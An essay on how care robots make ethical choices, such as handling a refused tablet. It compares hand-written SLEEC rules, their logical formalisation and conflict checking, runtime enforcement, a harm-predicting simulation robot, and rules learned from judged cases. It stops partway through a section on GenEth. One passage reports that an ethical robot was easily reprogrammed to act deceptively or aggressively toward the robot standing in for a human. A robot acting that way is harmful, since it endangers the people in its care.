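# Hand-written rules, learned rules and statistical models in the ethics of care robots

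## The ethical decisions a care robot faces

A care robot helps people who need care with their health or daily life, or keeps them company. Some lift and carry, others talk or lead exercises, and many remind people to eat, drink or take their medicine. This work regularly involves conflicts between goods, such as a person's safety and her wish to be left alone, so the robot's builders have to decide in some form how it will choose. Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build such choices into machines. Its designs differ mainly in where the ethical rule comes from. People may write the rule down, a program may derive it from cases that people have judged, or it may be implicit in the parameters of a trained statistical model.

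Refused medicine has been a test case in the field since at least 2008, when Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described an eldercare robot designed around it. Suppose a robot brings a care-home resident her morning tablet and she says no. The robot can accept the refusal and leave, come back in twenty minutes to remind her, or tell a nurse. Accepting the refusal respects her right to decide what goes into her body, and she may have a reason, such as nausea, that the robot's sensors can't detect. A second reminder is a small imposition and helps if she was only half awake, but enough reminders amount to pressure. A nurse can find out why she refused and judge whether it matters, but calling one bypasses the resident's decision and takes scarce staff time from other people. The right choice depends largely on whether the tablet is, say, a vitamin or a heart drug, how soon a missed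 dose does harm, whether she understands what she is refusing, and whether she also refused yesterday.

### What care robots do in 2026

Most robots now working in care do simple jobs. Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) reports that social robots in some German facilities routinely chat with residents and remind them to take their medicines. The Munich company Navel Robotics says 100 of its talking robots are in daily use in residential care, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. Chinese state media describe similar uses. A resident of a care centre in Wuzhen told Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, that robots bring meals and medicines. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, watched robots lead tai chi and play chess in Shenzhen. The evidence on whether such robots lighten the work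 of staff is limited and ambivalent, according to IFR's *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care*.

The best-documented robot in private homes is Stretch 4, a wheeled machine from the University of New Hampshire that costs nearly $30,000. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes its use in the home of Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old with dementia and a brain injury. The robot follows a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. It prompts him to eat lunch, drink water, exercise and take his medicine, but waits until he has gone into the bathroom before prompting him to wash. His wife now leaves him alone with it while she buys groceries.

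People choose the tasks for the robot described in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025). One household wanted a reminder to take a walk when the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit, and another needed an alarm for a man with a healing hip who sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. The project's researchers told Sanborn that the time of day triggers some prompts and the person's activity or location triggers others. In some cases, the software also recognises a pattern and starts helping without being asked. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, told Sanborn that generalist AI was not yet ready for robots that directly serve people in the community, so her team tailors the system to each family.

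By September 2026, the robot generated its prompts autonomously and needed no daily maintenance, according to UNH (2026). The university also says that the robot "ensures" that people comply with its prompts, but does not say what happens when somebody declines. One participant in the home trials asked for a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes for his walk, then came to resent it. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, told Sanborn that the reminder had begun to affect the man's sense of independence.

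Refusals and lapses are probably normal in this work. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), a robot led daily cognitive stimulation therapy sessions for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia. The participants completed just under half of the scheduled sessions, often because a relative helped to start them. Even that was higher than the usual completion rate for therapy led by family carers.

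Other designers have used a language model to talk with people about their medicine. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4o on Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. The robot first gives a spoken reminder, then combines speech with pointing, then escorts the person to the pill bottle and gives instructions for each movement. When the user is reluctant, the model follows prompts written to keep them motivated to finish. A trained model therefore composes the reply to a refusal, and its instructions already favour taking the tablet. The first study took place in a laboratory with only healthy adults and dementia-care stakeholders, so it did not test how a confused person who means no would respond to these replies.

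The next care robots may touch people as well as talk to them. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports surveys in which 115 nursing-home workers most wanted robots to support walking and to move people between bed, wheelchair and bath. Among 104 people aged 65 and over, 31.7% worried about a robot touching their body and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit. South Korea's health ministry plans to move gradually from pilot projects to supplying such robots.

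### Principles and duties

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's 1979 textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* set out four principles that are now standard in medical ethics and apply to the conflict over the tablet. Respect for autonomy means letting people make their own informed decisions. Beneficence means doing them good, non-maleficence means not harming them, and justice means sharing benefits, burdens and scarce resources fairly. Respect for autonomy supports accepting the resident's refusal. Beneficence supports another reminder, since the tablet would do her good. Non-maleficence supports calling the nurse once a missed dose becomes dangerous, but it also counts against nagging. Justice bears on whether to call the nurse, whose time must be shared among all the residents on the corridor.

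Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, used these principles, with explicability as a fifth, to sort the arguments in 248 publications on social robots for older people. Several goods appeared in arguments both for and against the robots, which were expected to restore privacy and to infringe it, and to sustain independent living and to deepen dependence. A designer therefore cannot settle the matter by favouring autonomy, because the same reminder can support it in one home and reduce it in another.

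Beauchamp and Childress did not give their principles a fixed ranking. They drew on the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 described prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in a particular case. For example, a person who has promised to meet a friend ought to stop for the victim of an accident on the way. The promise still has some force, so the person owes the friend an explanation. Likewise, a robot that calls the nurse still has reason to tell the resident that it has done so. Ross offered no formula for weighing duties and left it to judgement. A robot needs something to take the place of that judgement, and the rival designs differ in what they propose.

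### Implicit and explicit ethics

A robot can behave well without representing any duty. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

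The New Hampshire robot looks like an implicit agent. Wang and her colleagues weigh safety against independence with each family, and the robot runs the prompts that result. It would have to be an explicit agent to handle the refused tablet on its own if nobody had discussed the case beforehand.

Whether a statistical model can be explicit in this sense depends on the definition. Moor thought that a machine might acquire its ethics through neural network training. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, define the category more narrowly, requiring the normative premises to be identifiable in the program or its reasoning. A network that judges well using millions of numbers could meet Moor's definition but would have difficulty meeting the narrower one.

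Moor also distinguished competence from authority. A robot might be able to choose a person's next meal competently, but that person might still have good reason to prefer choosing it herself. Similarly, even a robot that could reliably tell when refusing the tablet was unwise would not, for that reason alone, have the right to overrule the refusal.

### Who supplies the rule, and whether people can read it

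The usual classification of designs goes back to Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach in 2005, and Tolmeijer and colleagues adopt it. In top-down design, people translate an existing ethical theory or professional code into a program. The program's behaviour is predictable, but the translation may omit part of the original. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from labelled examples, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail to extend what it learned to new cases. Hybrid design combines the two.

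The term "bottom-up" is too coarse for care robots, because it covers both programs that learn a readable rule and programs that don't. It is more useful to distinguish systems by who or what supplies the rule and whether people can read it. People write a hand-written rule as an explicit condition and duty before the robot goes into use, and anyone can read it. SLEEC rules, which set down social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are of this kind. A program derives a learned symbolic rule from cases that people have judged, and people can read the result. Training a statistical model, such as a neural network, adjusts numerical parameters, and nobody can read a rule from them. For example, given fifty refusals that nurses had judged, a rule learner might produce a sentence about dangerous doses, while a neural network might give the same verdicts without producing a readable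 rule. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a statistical model with explicit rules.

Expressiveness is the range of moral distinctions an approach can represent. If the robot's only record of the conversation is a yes-or-no entry for "refused", it cannot treat "not now" differently from "never again". Brittleness is the tendency to fail in situations that the designers or the training data did not cover, such as when the resident takes the tablet and hides it under her tongue. Moor thought that probably the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lack common sense, which leaves them weak in open and unpredictable surroundings.

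A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision. If a robot calls the nurse because a timer ran out but tells the resident that it called out of concern for her heart, its explanation is unfaithful, even though it is considerate.

### Facts, rules, defaults and exceptions

Both kinds of readable rule rest on a little logic, which four lines can show:

- Fact: The resident has refused this tablet.
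- Rule: If a resident has refused a tablet and missing it is dangerous, tell the nurse.
- Default with an exception: If a resident has refused a tablet, accept the refusal, unless missing it is dangerous.
- Later fact: Missing this tablet is dangerous.

A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true whenever they all are. The two facts and the rule together entail that the robot should tell the nurse. Without the later fact, ordinary deductive logic gives no answer, because nothing establishes whether missing the tablet is dangerous. Many logic programs fill such gaps by negation as failure, treating a statement as false when they cannot prove it. The program cannot prove that missing the tablet is dangerous, so the default applies and the robot accepts the refusal. Once somebody enters the later fact, the program withdraws that conclusion and the robot tells the nurse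 instead. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because adding a fact can remove an earlier conclusion.

If the pharmacist forgot to fill in the field for danger, the program treats a missed dose as safe. The designer can reverse the default, so that the robot tells the nurse unless the record shows the missed dose to be harmless, but then a blank field produces an unnecessary call. Choosing between these defaults is itself an ethical decision. Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic programming method that handles defaults and exceptions through negation as failure. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from positive and negative examples.

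### What researchers had built by 2020

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues gives the fullest picture of the field before language models reached care robots. They found 49 papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. In their appendix, they classify 31 entries as top-down, 7 as bottom-up and 12 as hybrid, with one paper entered twice because it presents two systems. Only about a tenth of the papers relied on learning alone, partly because Tolmeijer and colleagues looked for ethical theories programmed directly into the machine. Their categories also differ from the contrast drawn above, since the hybrid group includes both a neural network that classifies moral cases and two of the Andersons' systems that learn readable principles.

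Over half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest gave formal proofs that a system meets its specification, and the others tested systems against expert judgement, lay opinion or the law. Nearly 35% of the systems explained their output. About three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand, which meant deciding in advance which features of the situation counted. The two systems filed under home care, both designs for household robots that pick the action with the highest utility, had no evaluation. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmark for comparing the systems and no consensus on what the correct answers would be.

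## The case for rules written by hand

Care homes already use written rules, such as who may open the medicine cupboard and when to ring the family after a fall. The case for hand-written rules in robots is largely that they extend this practice. If the robot's rule for a refused tablet is an ordinary sentence, residents' families and nurses can read it before the robot arrives and object if it would call a nurse too late or too often. Engineers can check the sentence against the robot's other rules. If the rule works badly, the home can replace it without changing the rest of the robot.

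In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) suggest that families will probably want an assurance that moral principles regulate a robot before they leave an elderly parent in its care. They also thought that people had to write the rules because machines coped badly with dilemmas that depend heavily on context. Machine learning has improved since 2022, which weakens the second reason, but it still does not provide rules that families can read.

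### Proving what a robot will do

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, wanted a guarantee as well as a readable rule. They proposed that a robot should act only when there is a proof that an ethical code selected by people permits the action. The proof uses a deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. They wanted to prove that the robot takes only permissible actions and that it performs every relevant action that is obligatory for it, except where obligations tie or conflict. Without the second requirement, a robot could pass by doing nothing while a patient waited for a painkiller.

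The overseers first choose the code. They may mix theories, for instance weighing harms and benefits when setting doses of painkiller but applying strict duties to mercy killing. Logicians then write the code as formulas, adding general truths about time, events and actions, along with local details such as the hospital's floor plan. A program called a theorem prover then searches for a proof that the proposed action is permissible. If it cannot settle the question, the robot waits while the overseers work out an answer. Bringsjord and colleagues chose a style of proof close to ordinary argument so that the overseers could follow it.

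Supporters of hand-written rules prefer proof to testing because a robot can behave well in every trial and still misbehave in the next case. A proof covers every case its premises describe, but it doesn't protect against a false premise, such as a formula that lists a heart drug as a vitamin.

Their worked example is set in an intensive care unit, where two robots are on night duty. One looks after a patient on life support, and the other looks after a patient in severe pain whose medicine is expensive. The first robot could switch off the life support to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. The second could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues then compare four codes:

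- The harsh code obliges the first robot to switch off the life support.
- The extended harsh code also obliges the second robot to delay the painkiller.
- The kind code obliges the second robot not to delay the painkiller.
- The extended kind code also obliges the first robot to keep the life support on.

The prover checks whether each code implies the best outcome, in which both patients get proper care. Only the extended kind code does. The shorter kind code contains nothing cruel, and a committee might well approve it, but it has no clause about life support, a gap that the attempted proof exposes. The result assumes that both robots carry out their obligations, so it leaves open whether the machines would work as designed.

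Apart from the time that such proofs can take, Bringsjord and colleagues saw two main difficulties. One is that people break rules. They illustrate it with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, here about a surgeon called Jones:

- Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
- It ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he is going to.
- If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
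- Jones does not operate.

This story could happen, but its four statements produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic. The first two entail that Jones ought to tell the patient, the last two entail that he ought not to, and an axiom of the logic rules out opposite obligations. A care robot would face the same kind of situation whenever it called a nurse who ought to come and did not, because its next duty would depend on someone else's failure. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them.

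The other difficulty is that ethicists and computer scientists must be able to state the governing principles in plain language before anyone can formalise them. Bringsjord and colleagues advised against using robots for life-or-death work where this cannot be done.

### Writing the rules with the people concerned

Bringsjord and colleagues took no position on which code people should choose. Townsend and colleagues address the earlier step of producing one, with a method for writing SLEEC rules. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It can handle clothes, see, talk, operate the home's automation system and contact a human support team. Its user wears a smartwatch that detects falls.

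Townsend and colleagues first list the principles that matter in that setting. They start from Ross's seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add others from medical ethics, law, professional codes and cultural and religious sources. They then look for places where a principle bears on something the robot can do. "Respect autonomy" is too vague to program, so the team picks a concrete stand-in, called a proxy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses assent as a proxy for autonomy and links it to the robot's ability to recognise speech. A preliminary rule might then be that the robot asks before it starts to dress someone.

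The team takes each preliminary rule to users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, advocacy groups and others, who raise concerns and point out conflicts. The team addresses each concern by adding an exception where it can. It then asks whether the exception raises new concerns, and moves on to the next rule when nobody has further concerns.

A single principle can lead to very different rules. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a robot respecting a person's dignity might address her as Doctor or Rabbi, keep her medical details confidential, let her make her own tea if she prefers, and help her put on religious dress. Few engineers would think of all of these without asking anyone.

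The process can also change the robot. Calinescu and colleagues reason that a robot that can recognise when a patient is unwell should also be able to call for help, so its designers may have to add a communication channel. If no stable combination of rules and abilities emerges, they recommend abandoning the project, which they consider a good result.

Townsend and colleagues accept that no set of rules captures everything that privacy means, and that no amount of discussion will settle every disagreement. They think consultation still makes the outcome legitimate. That seems right but incomplete, because if half the residents want the robot to report every refused tablet and half do not, somebody still has to choose what it does.

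### The curtain rule, case by case

A SLEEC rule has a default duty followed by exceptions, in the form "if, then, unless, in which case". The standard example comes from a nursing home. If the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

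Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out how to translate sentences of the form "A unless B, in which case C" into logic. The difficulty is the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away when she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there. Strictly, the sentence means only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. Likewise, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't specify what to do when the user is undressed. The "in which case" clause specifies this, so the full sentence means that A holds if B is false, and C holds if B is true.

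Each further exception sits inside the one before it. For the curtain rule, Troquard and colleagues use three letters for what the robot senses: *a* (the user asks for open curtains), *d* (the user is dressed) and *h* (the user is highly distressed). Three more stand for duties: *o* (open the curtains), *n* (do not open them) and *s* (say why not). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if, then", the rule becomes three formulas:

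1. *a* ∧ *d* → *o*
2. *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*
3. *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*

The robot's duty is whatever these formulas and its observations together entail.

| User asks? | Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Duty | Formula used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | Leave them closed and say why | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains | 3 |
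| No | Either | Either | None from this rule | None |

When the calm, undressed user asks, *a* is true, and *d* and *h* are false. Formula 1 applies only if she is dressed, and formula 3 only if she is highly distressed, so neither applies. Every condition of formula 2 holds, so the robot has the duties *n* and *s*. If she becomes highly distressed, formula 2 stops applying and formula 3 gives the robot the duty to open the curtains.

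The robot should also not gain duties that the rule does not impose. To check this for a dressed and distressed user, Troquard and colleagues make *a*, *d*, *h* and *o* true and *n* and *s* false. All three formulas hold under that assignment, even though it includes no duty to keep the curtains closed. The facts and the rule therefore do not entail that duty.

The formulas also give some answers when the robot's information is incomplete. Suppose the camera fails and the robot cannot tell whether the user is dressed. If she asks for the curtains to be opened and is highly distressed, the robot should open them, because formula 1 requires this if she is dressed and formula 3 requires it if she is not. If she asks and is calm, classical logic yields no duty. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in answer set programming and in Prolog, an older logic programming language, and both use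 negation as failure. With no record that the user is dressed, those programs treat her as undressed, so the calm user's curtains stay closed. This protects her privacy, but the robot may be refusing her request when she is fully dressed.

Some duties exclude each other, but their symbols do not show this. The logic treats *o* and *n* as unrelated, so a second rule could produce a duty to open the curtains alongside the duty not to, without causing a contradiction. Somebody has to add a statement that the two duties cannot both hold.

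The order of the exceptions matters too. When a resident refuses a tablet, a sensible rule has the robot accept the refusal unless a missed dose is dangerous. In that case the robot tells the nurse, unless she already knows, in which case it accepts the refusal. If the conditions for the two exceptions were swapped, the robot would accept a dangerous refusal that the nurse didn't know about, and would tell her only if she already knew.

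Writing the curtain rule out like this makes it easy to criticise. A carer reading the fourth row of the table might ask why the robot doesn't offer the distressed user a dressing gown first. Nobody wrote that step into the rule, and she can propose adding it.

### Finding conflicts before the robot is in use

A rule that looks sensible alone may clash with another, particularly when people from several professions write the rules. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), eight people with backgrounds including law, medicine, philosophy and engineering wrote 233 rules for several systems. An early version of the LEGOS-SLEEC software found 40 faults, or about one for every six rules.

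The software translates the rules into logic and searches for sequences of events that reveal problems. It can find a rule that nobody could trigger without breaking some rule, a pair that clashes only in certain situations, or a rule that adds nothing to the others. It can also show that the rules together forbid something the system is meant to do, or that they permit a harm. It can detect a harm only if somebody has already described it as a concern.

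*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applied an extended version to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and can change that choice later. One rule required outdoor tracking of vital signs to be under way within 300 seconds of its start. Another prohibited outdoor tracking once the system had applied a partial-consent setting. If the patient switched to partial consent while outdoor tracking was running, the system could not obey both rules. The software identified the two rules and the situation in which they clashed while the system was still being designed.

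Two requirements engineers and the engineer responsible for the sensor system then met to resolve the clash the software had revealed. The system's engineer explained that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it when consent is partial, and they removed the rule against outdoor tracking. So the sensors would still record outdoors even if a patient withdrew consent to outdoor tracking. This may be a reasonable compromise, but no patient was present when the engineers made it.

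Calinescu and colleagues give an example closer to a care robot, in which a robot supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds the person on the floor, it must call within four minutes if she assents, but must not call during those four minutes if she doesn't. Suppose she falls, declines help, and the smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards. The smoke rule requires a call that the fall rule forbids. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves time to meet the smoke rule's deadline. However, this shortens the protection for a refusal after every fall, including the great majority with no smoke. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would leave her more say.

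A second check of the same rules found a worse fault. The fall rule forbade the robot to call for help without the person's assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule blocked the call when help was most needed. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive, such as asking if she is all right and checking for a reply.

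Engineers can also check a robot's design against the rules. In another of Calinescu and colleagues' examples, the designers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The verification software produces a sequence of events in which the robot keeps fetching ingredients for a meal while the person lies on the floor, and the call goes out after the four-minute limit. The designers can correct this mistake before anybody falls.

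### Running the rules on a robot

Most of this work concerns rules on paper or in a design. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a software layer that applies the rules while a robot is working. It turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is asleep", works out which duties follow, and passes them to the robot's control software, where they override other plans. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the robot's program, staff can revise them without rebuilding the program.

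De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes keep to their diet and exercises in a rehabilitation centre. The rules cover closing the door for privacy, sharing medical data and waking a patient for a meal, among other things. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why he cannot eat yet. If his glucose is low, it instead gives him an approved snack and informs the nurse. Each part of a rule has a note listing the principles it serves or sacrifices. The note on refusing food lists a gain in avoiding harm and a loss of dignity and autonomy. These notes let anyone who thinks the centre has struck the wrong balance find the exact line to dispute.

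Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews, and De Sanctis and colleagues revised them after each round. One expert helped add a rule for patients who complain of being tired. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data without consent. One saw this as a legal requirement, while two thought the rule protected autonomy. Overall, the experts found the rules clear and generally correct. But they were academics in computing fields who had themselves published on SLEEC rules, and De Sanctis and colleagues had recruited them by convenience, so nurses and patients might have raised different objections.

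For the main test, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions and listed the duties the rules implied in each. The software produced the expected duty in all 750. The robot received its duty an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after, so a patient would hardly notice the delay. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds on average, and communication and other processing took most of the rest.

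These are good results for the software, but the test was narrow. A program on a small wheeled robot supplied the conditions, in place of cameras and microphones, and stood in for the robot's actions. If a case specified that the patient was asleep, the software received that as a fact. A real robot would have to work out whether the patient was asleep or only had their eyes closed, and if it got this wrong, it could apply a correct rule to the wrong situation.

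The expected answers also came from the rules. Suppose a hungry patient with normal glucose asks for a biscuit at four in the afternoon. The software passes if the robot explains why he must wait, whether or not it is right to make him wait. The 750 successes therefore show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. The exercise rule, for example, can miss a patient's pain. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete and that a robot may then act unacceptably in situations the rules do not cover.

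They also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This showed that the software could control a real robot. The prototype did not yet implement the time limits in some of the rules.

### A rule about predicted harm

SLEEC rules specify the situations in which each duty applies. The roboticists Alan Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst tried a hand-written rule that specifies an outcome instead, and left the robot to work out which actions would lead to it. Their rule follows the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing.

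*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a robot that carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The robot simulates how each action open to it would affect itself and anyone nearby, then compares the predicted outcomes. If the simulation shows a person heading into danger and the robot could prevent it, a hand-written rule has the robot step in. The rule covers many situations that nobody has listed, provided the simulation predicts them correctly.

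Robots played the humans in the experiments. In one set of five trials with NAO humanoids, the robot playing the human walked towards a danger zone. The ethical robot reliably left its own route and moved into that robot's path. The robot playing the human stopped to avoid a collision, and the ethical robot then continued to its own goal.

In some experiments the ethical robot could call out "danger!" before intervening. If the other robot replied that it understood, the ethical robot reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on. This is a crude version of respecting an informed refusal. Copying it directly would be unsafe in dementia care, where a person may say she understands when she does not.

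The results were worse when two robots headed for danger at once. Winfield and his colleagues had deliberately given the ethical robot no rule for choosing between them. In three of five trials with NAO robots, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Small wheeled robots had behaved the same way in earlier tests. This happened partly because the robot recalculated about once a second, so a slight change in the predictions could reverse its choice. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". Another hand-written rule, such as staying with the first choice unless it becomes hopeless, might fix this, but somebody has to foresee the need for it.

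The ethical robot predicted only that the others would continue in a straight line at the same speed unless something blocked them. In a related experiment on avoiding collisions, two robots with the same kind of simulation approached each other five times. On one run, each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight on, and they turned into each other's path before getting past. A frail person who stops, sways or reaches for a handrail would be much harder to predict.

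Winfield also reports that it was surprisingly easy to turn an ethical robot into a deceptive one that behaved competitively or aggressively towards the robot playing the human. A care home that wants to be able to change its robot's rules therefore has to control who else can change them.

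## The case for rules learned from judged cases

People who write a robot's rules by hand have to agree on the rules. Supporters of learned symbolic rules think experts agree more readily about cases. Nurses and ethicists might disagree about how much harm justifies a second reminder, yet agree at once that a robot should ask again when a resident who is barely awake waves away her heart tablet. Given enough such verdicts, a program can search for a rule that reproduces them. People can then read the rule and object to it, as they could with a hand-written one.

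The approach also addresses Ross's lack of a formula for weighing prima facie duties. His defenders hold that in particular cases it is still obvious which duty should prevail, as the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson point out in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015). The Andersons use those obvious cases as training data. They accept that ethicists disagree about some matters, but expect agreement in areas such as eldercare, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. Where ethicists have reached no consensus, the Andersons think a machine should not make the decision.

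Cases may also be easier to supply than rules. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) argues that the principles of medical ethics are too abstract to apply directly, and that experts cannot write intermediate rules for every situation a care robot will meet. The consultations behind SLEEC rules are meant to produce those intermediate rules by adding exceptions one at a time.

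The usual learning method is inductive logic programming (ILP). *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a logic-programming tool for legal decisions, presents induction as the inverse of deduction. Deduction derives verdicts from facts and rules, while ILP starts with facts and verdicts and looks for rules that would entail those verdicts. The background knowledge *B* and the hypothesis *H*, which is the candidate set of rules, must together entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

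### Four refused treatments

The Andersons began with a simpler theory. For each action, their program JEREMY, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, multiplied the pleasure or displeasure each person might feel by its likelihood and added up the results. They replaced it because most ethicists think such a theory can permit serious wrongs, such as killing one person to save five. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes its successor, MedEthEx, which learns how to balance several duties.

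MedEthEx advises on a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action receives a score for non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. For a refusal to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the medical situation well enough and be sufficiently free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

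The program learned from four patients:

- A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. The worker should accept.
- A man refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept, since so little is at stake.
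- A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months in relative comfort, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
- A man refuses safe, simple surgery to remove a large benign growth from his face. He has resigned himself to life as an outcast, and his doctor thinks he is depressed. The worker should try again.

MedEthEx works with duty differentials, which measure how much more one action satisfies a duty than another does. It calculates them by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's. The scores below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

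| Refused treatment | Better action | Its scores | Scores of the other action | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, +3 |
| Symptom relief | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| Surgery | Try again | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each row gives four negative examples, which the rule must not cover. From these eight examples, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of four conditions holds:

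1. Its autonomy differential is at least 3.
2. Its differentials are at least −1 for non-maleficence, −3 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy.
3. Its differentials are at least 1 for non-maleficence and −2 for autonomy.
4. Its differentials are at least 3 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy.

Anderson and colleagues explain that, under the learned rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They note that this fits Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good.

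The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores, from three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, and the learned rule gives an answer for each. In the nine with a fully autonomous refusal, the worker should accept it under the rule's first condition. Of the other nine, the worker should accept the refusal in two and try again in seven.

Getting fourteen correct answers from four examples is impressive, but the dilemma is small and orderly. The religious patient's case alone settled eight others. The answers counted as correct came from the work of two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues took to reflect a general consensus. The restriction to competent adults also matters in a care home, where dementia may leave a resident unable to make the decision.

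The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, an early eldercare system, replacing "try again" with "notify the overseer". A doctor enters the greatest harm a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take to occur. The duty scores then change as the hours pass, until they meet the rule's condition for notifying the overseer.

### How GenEth finds a rule

For MedEthEx, the researchers chose the duties and their scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present a more general program that builds up the duties, the scales and the rule together in a dialogue with an ethicist. GenEth represents an action as a list of duty scores and a case as a list of duty differentials. Its rule, which Anderson and Anderson call a principle, has this form:

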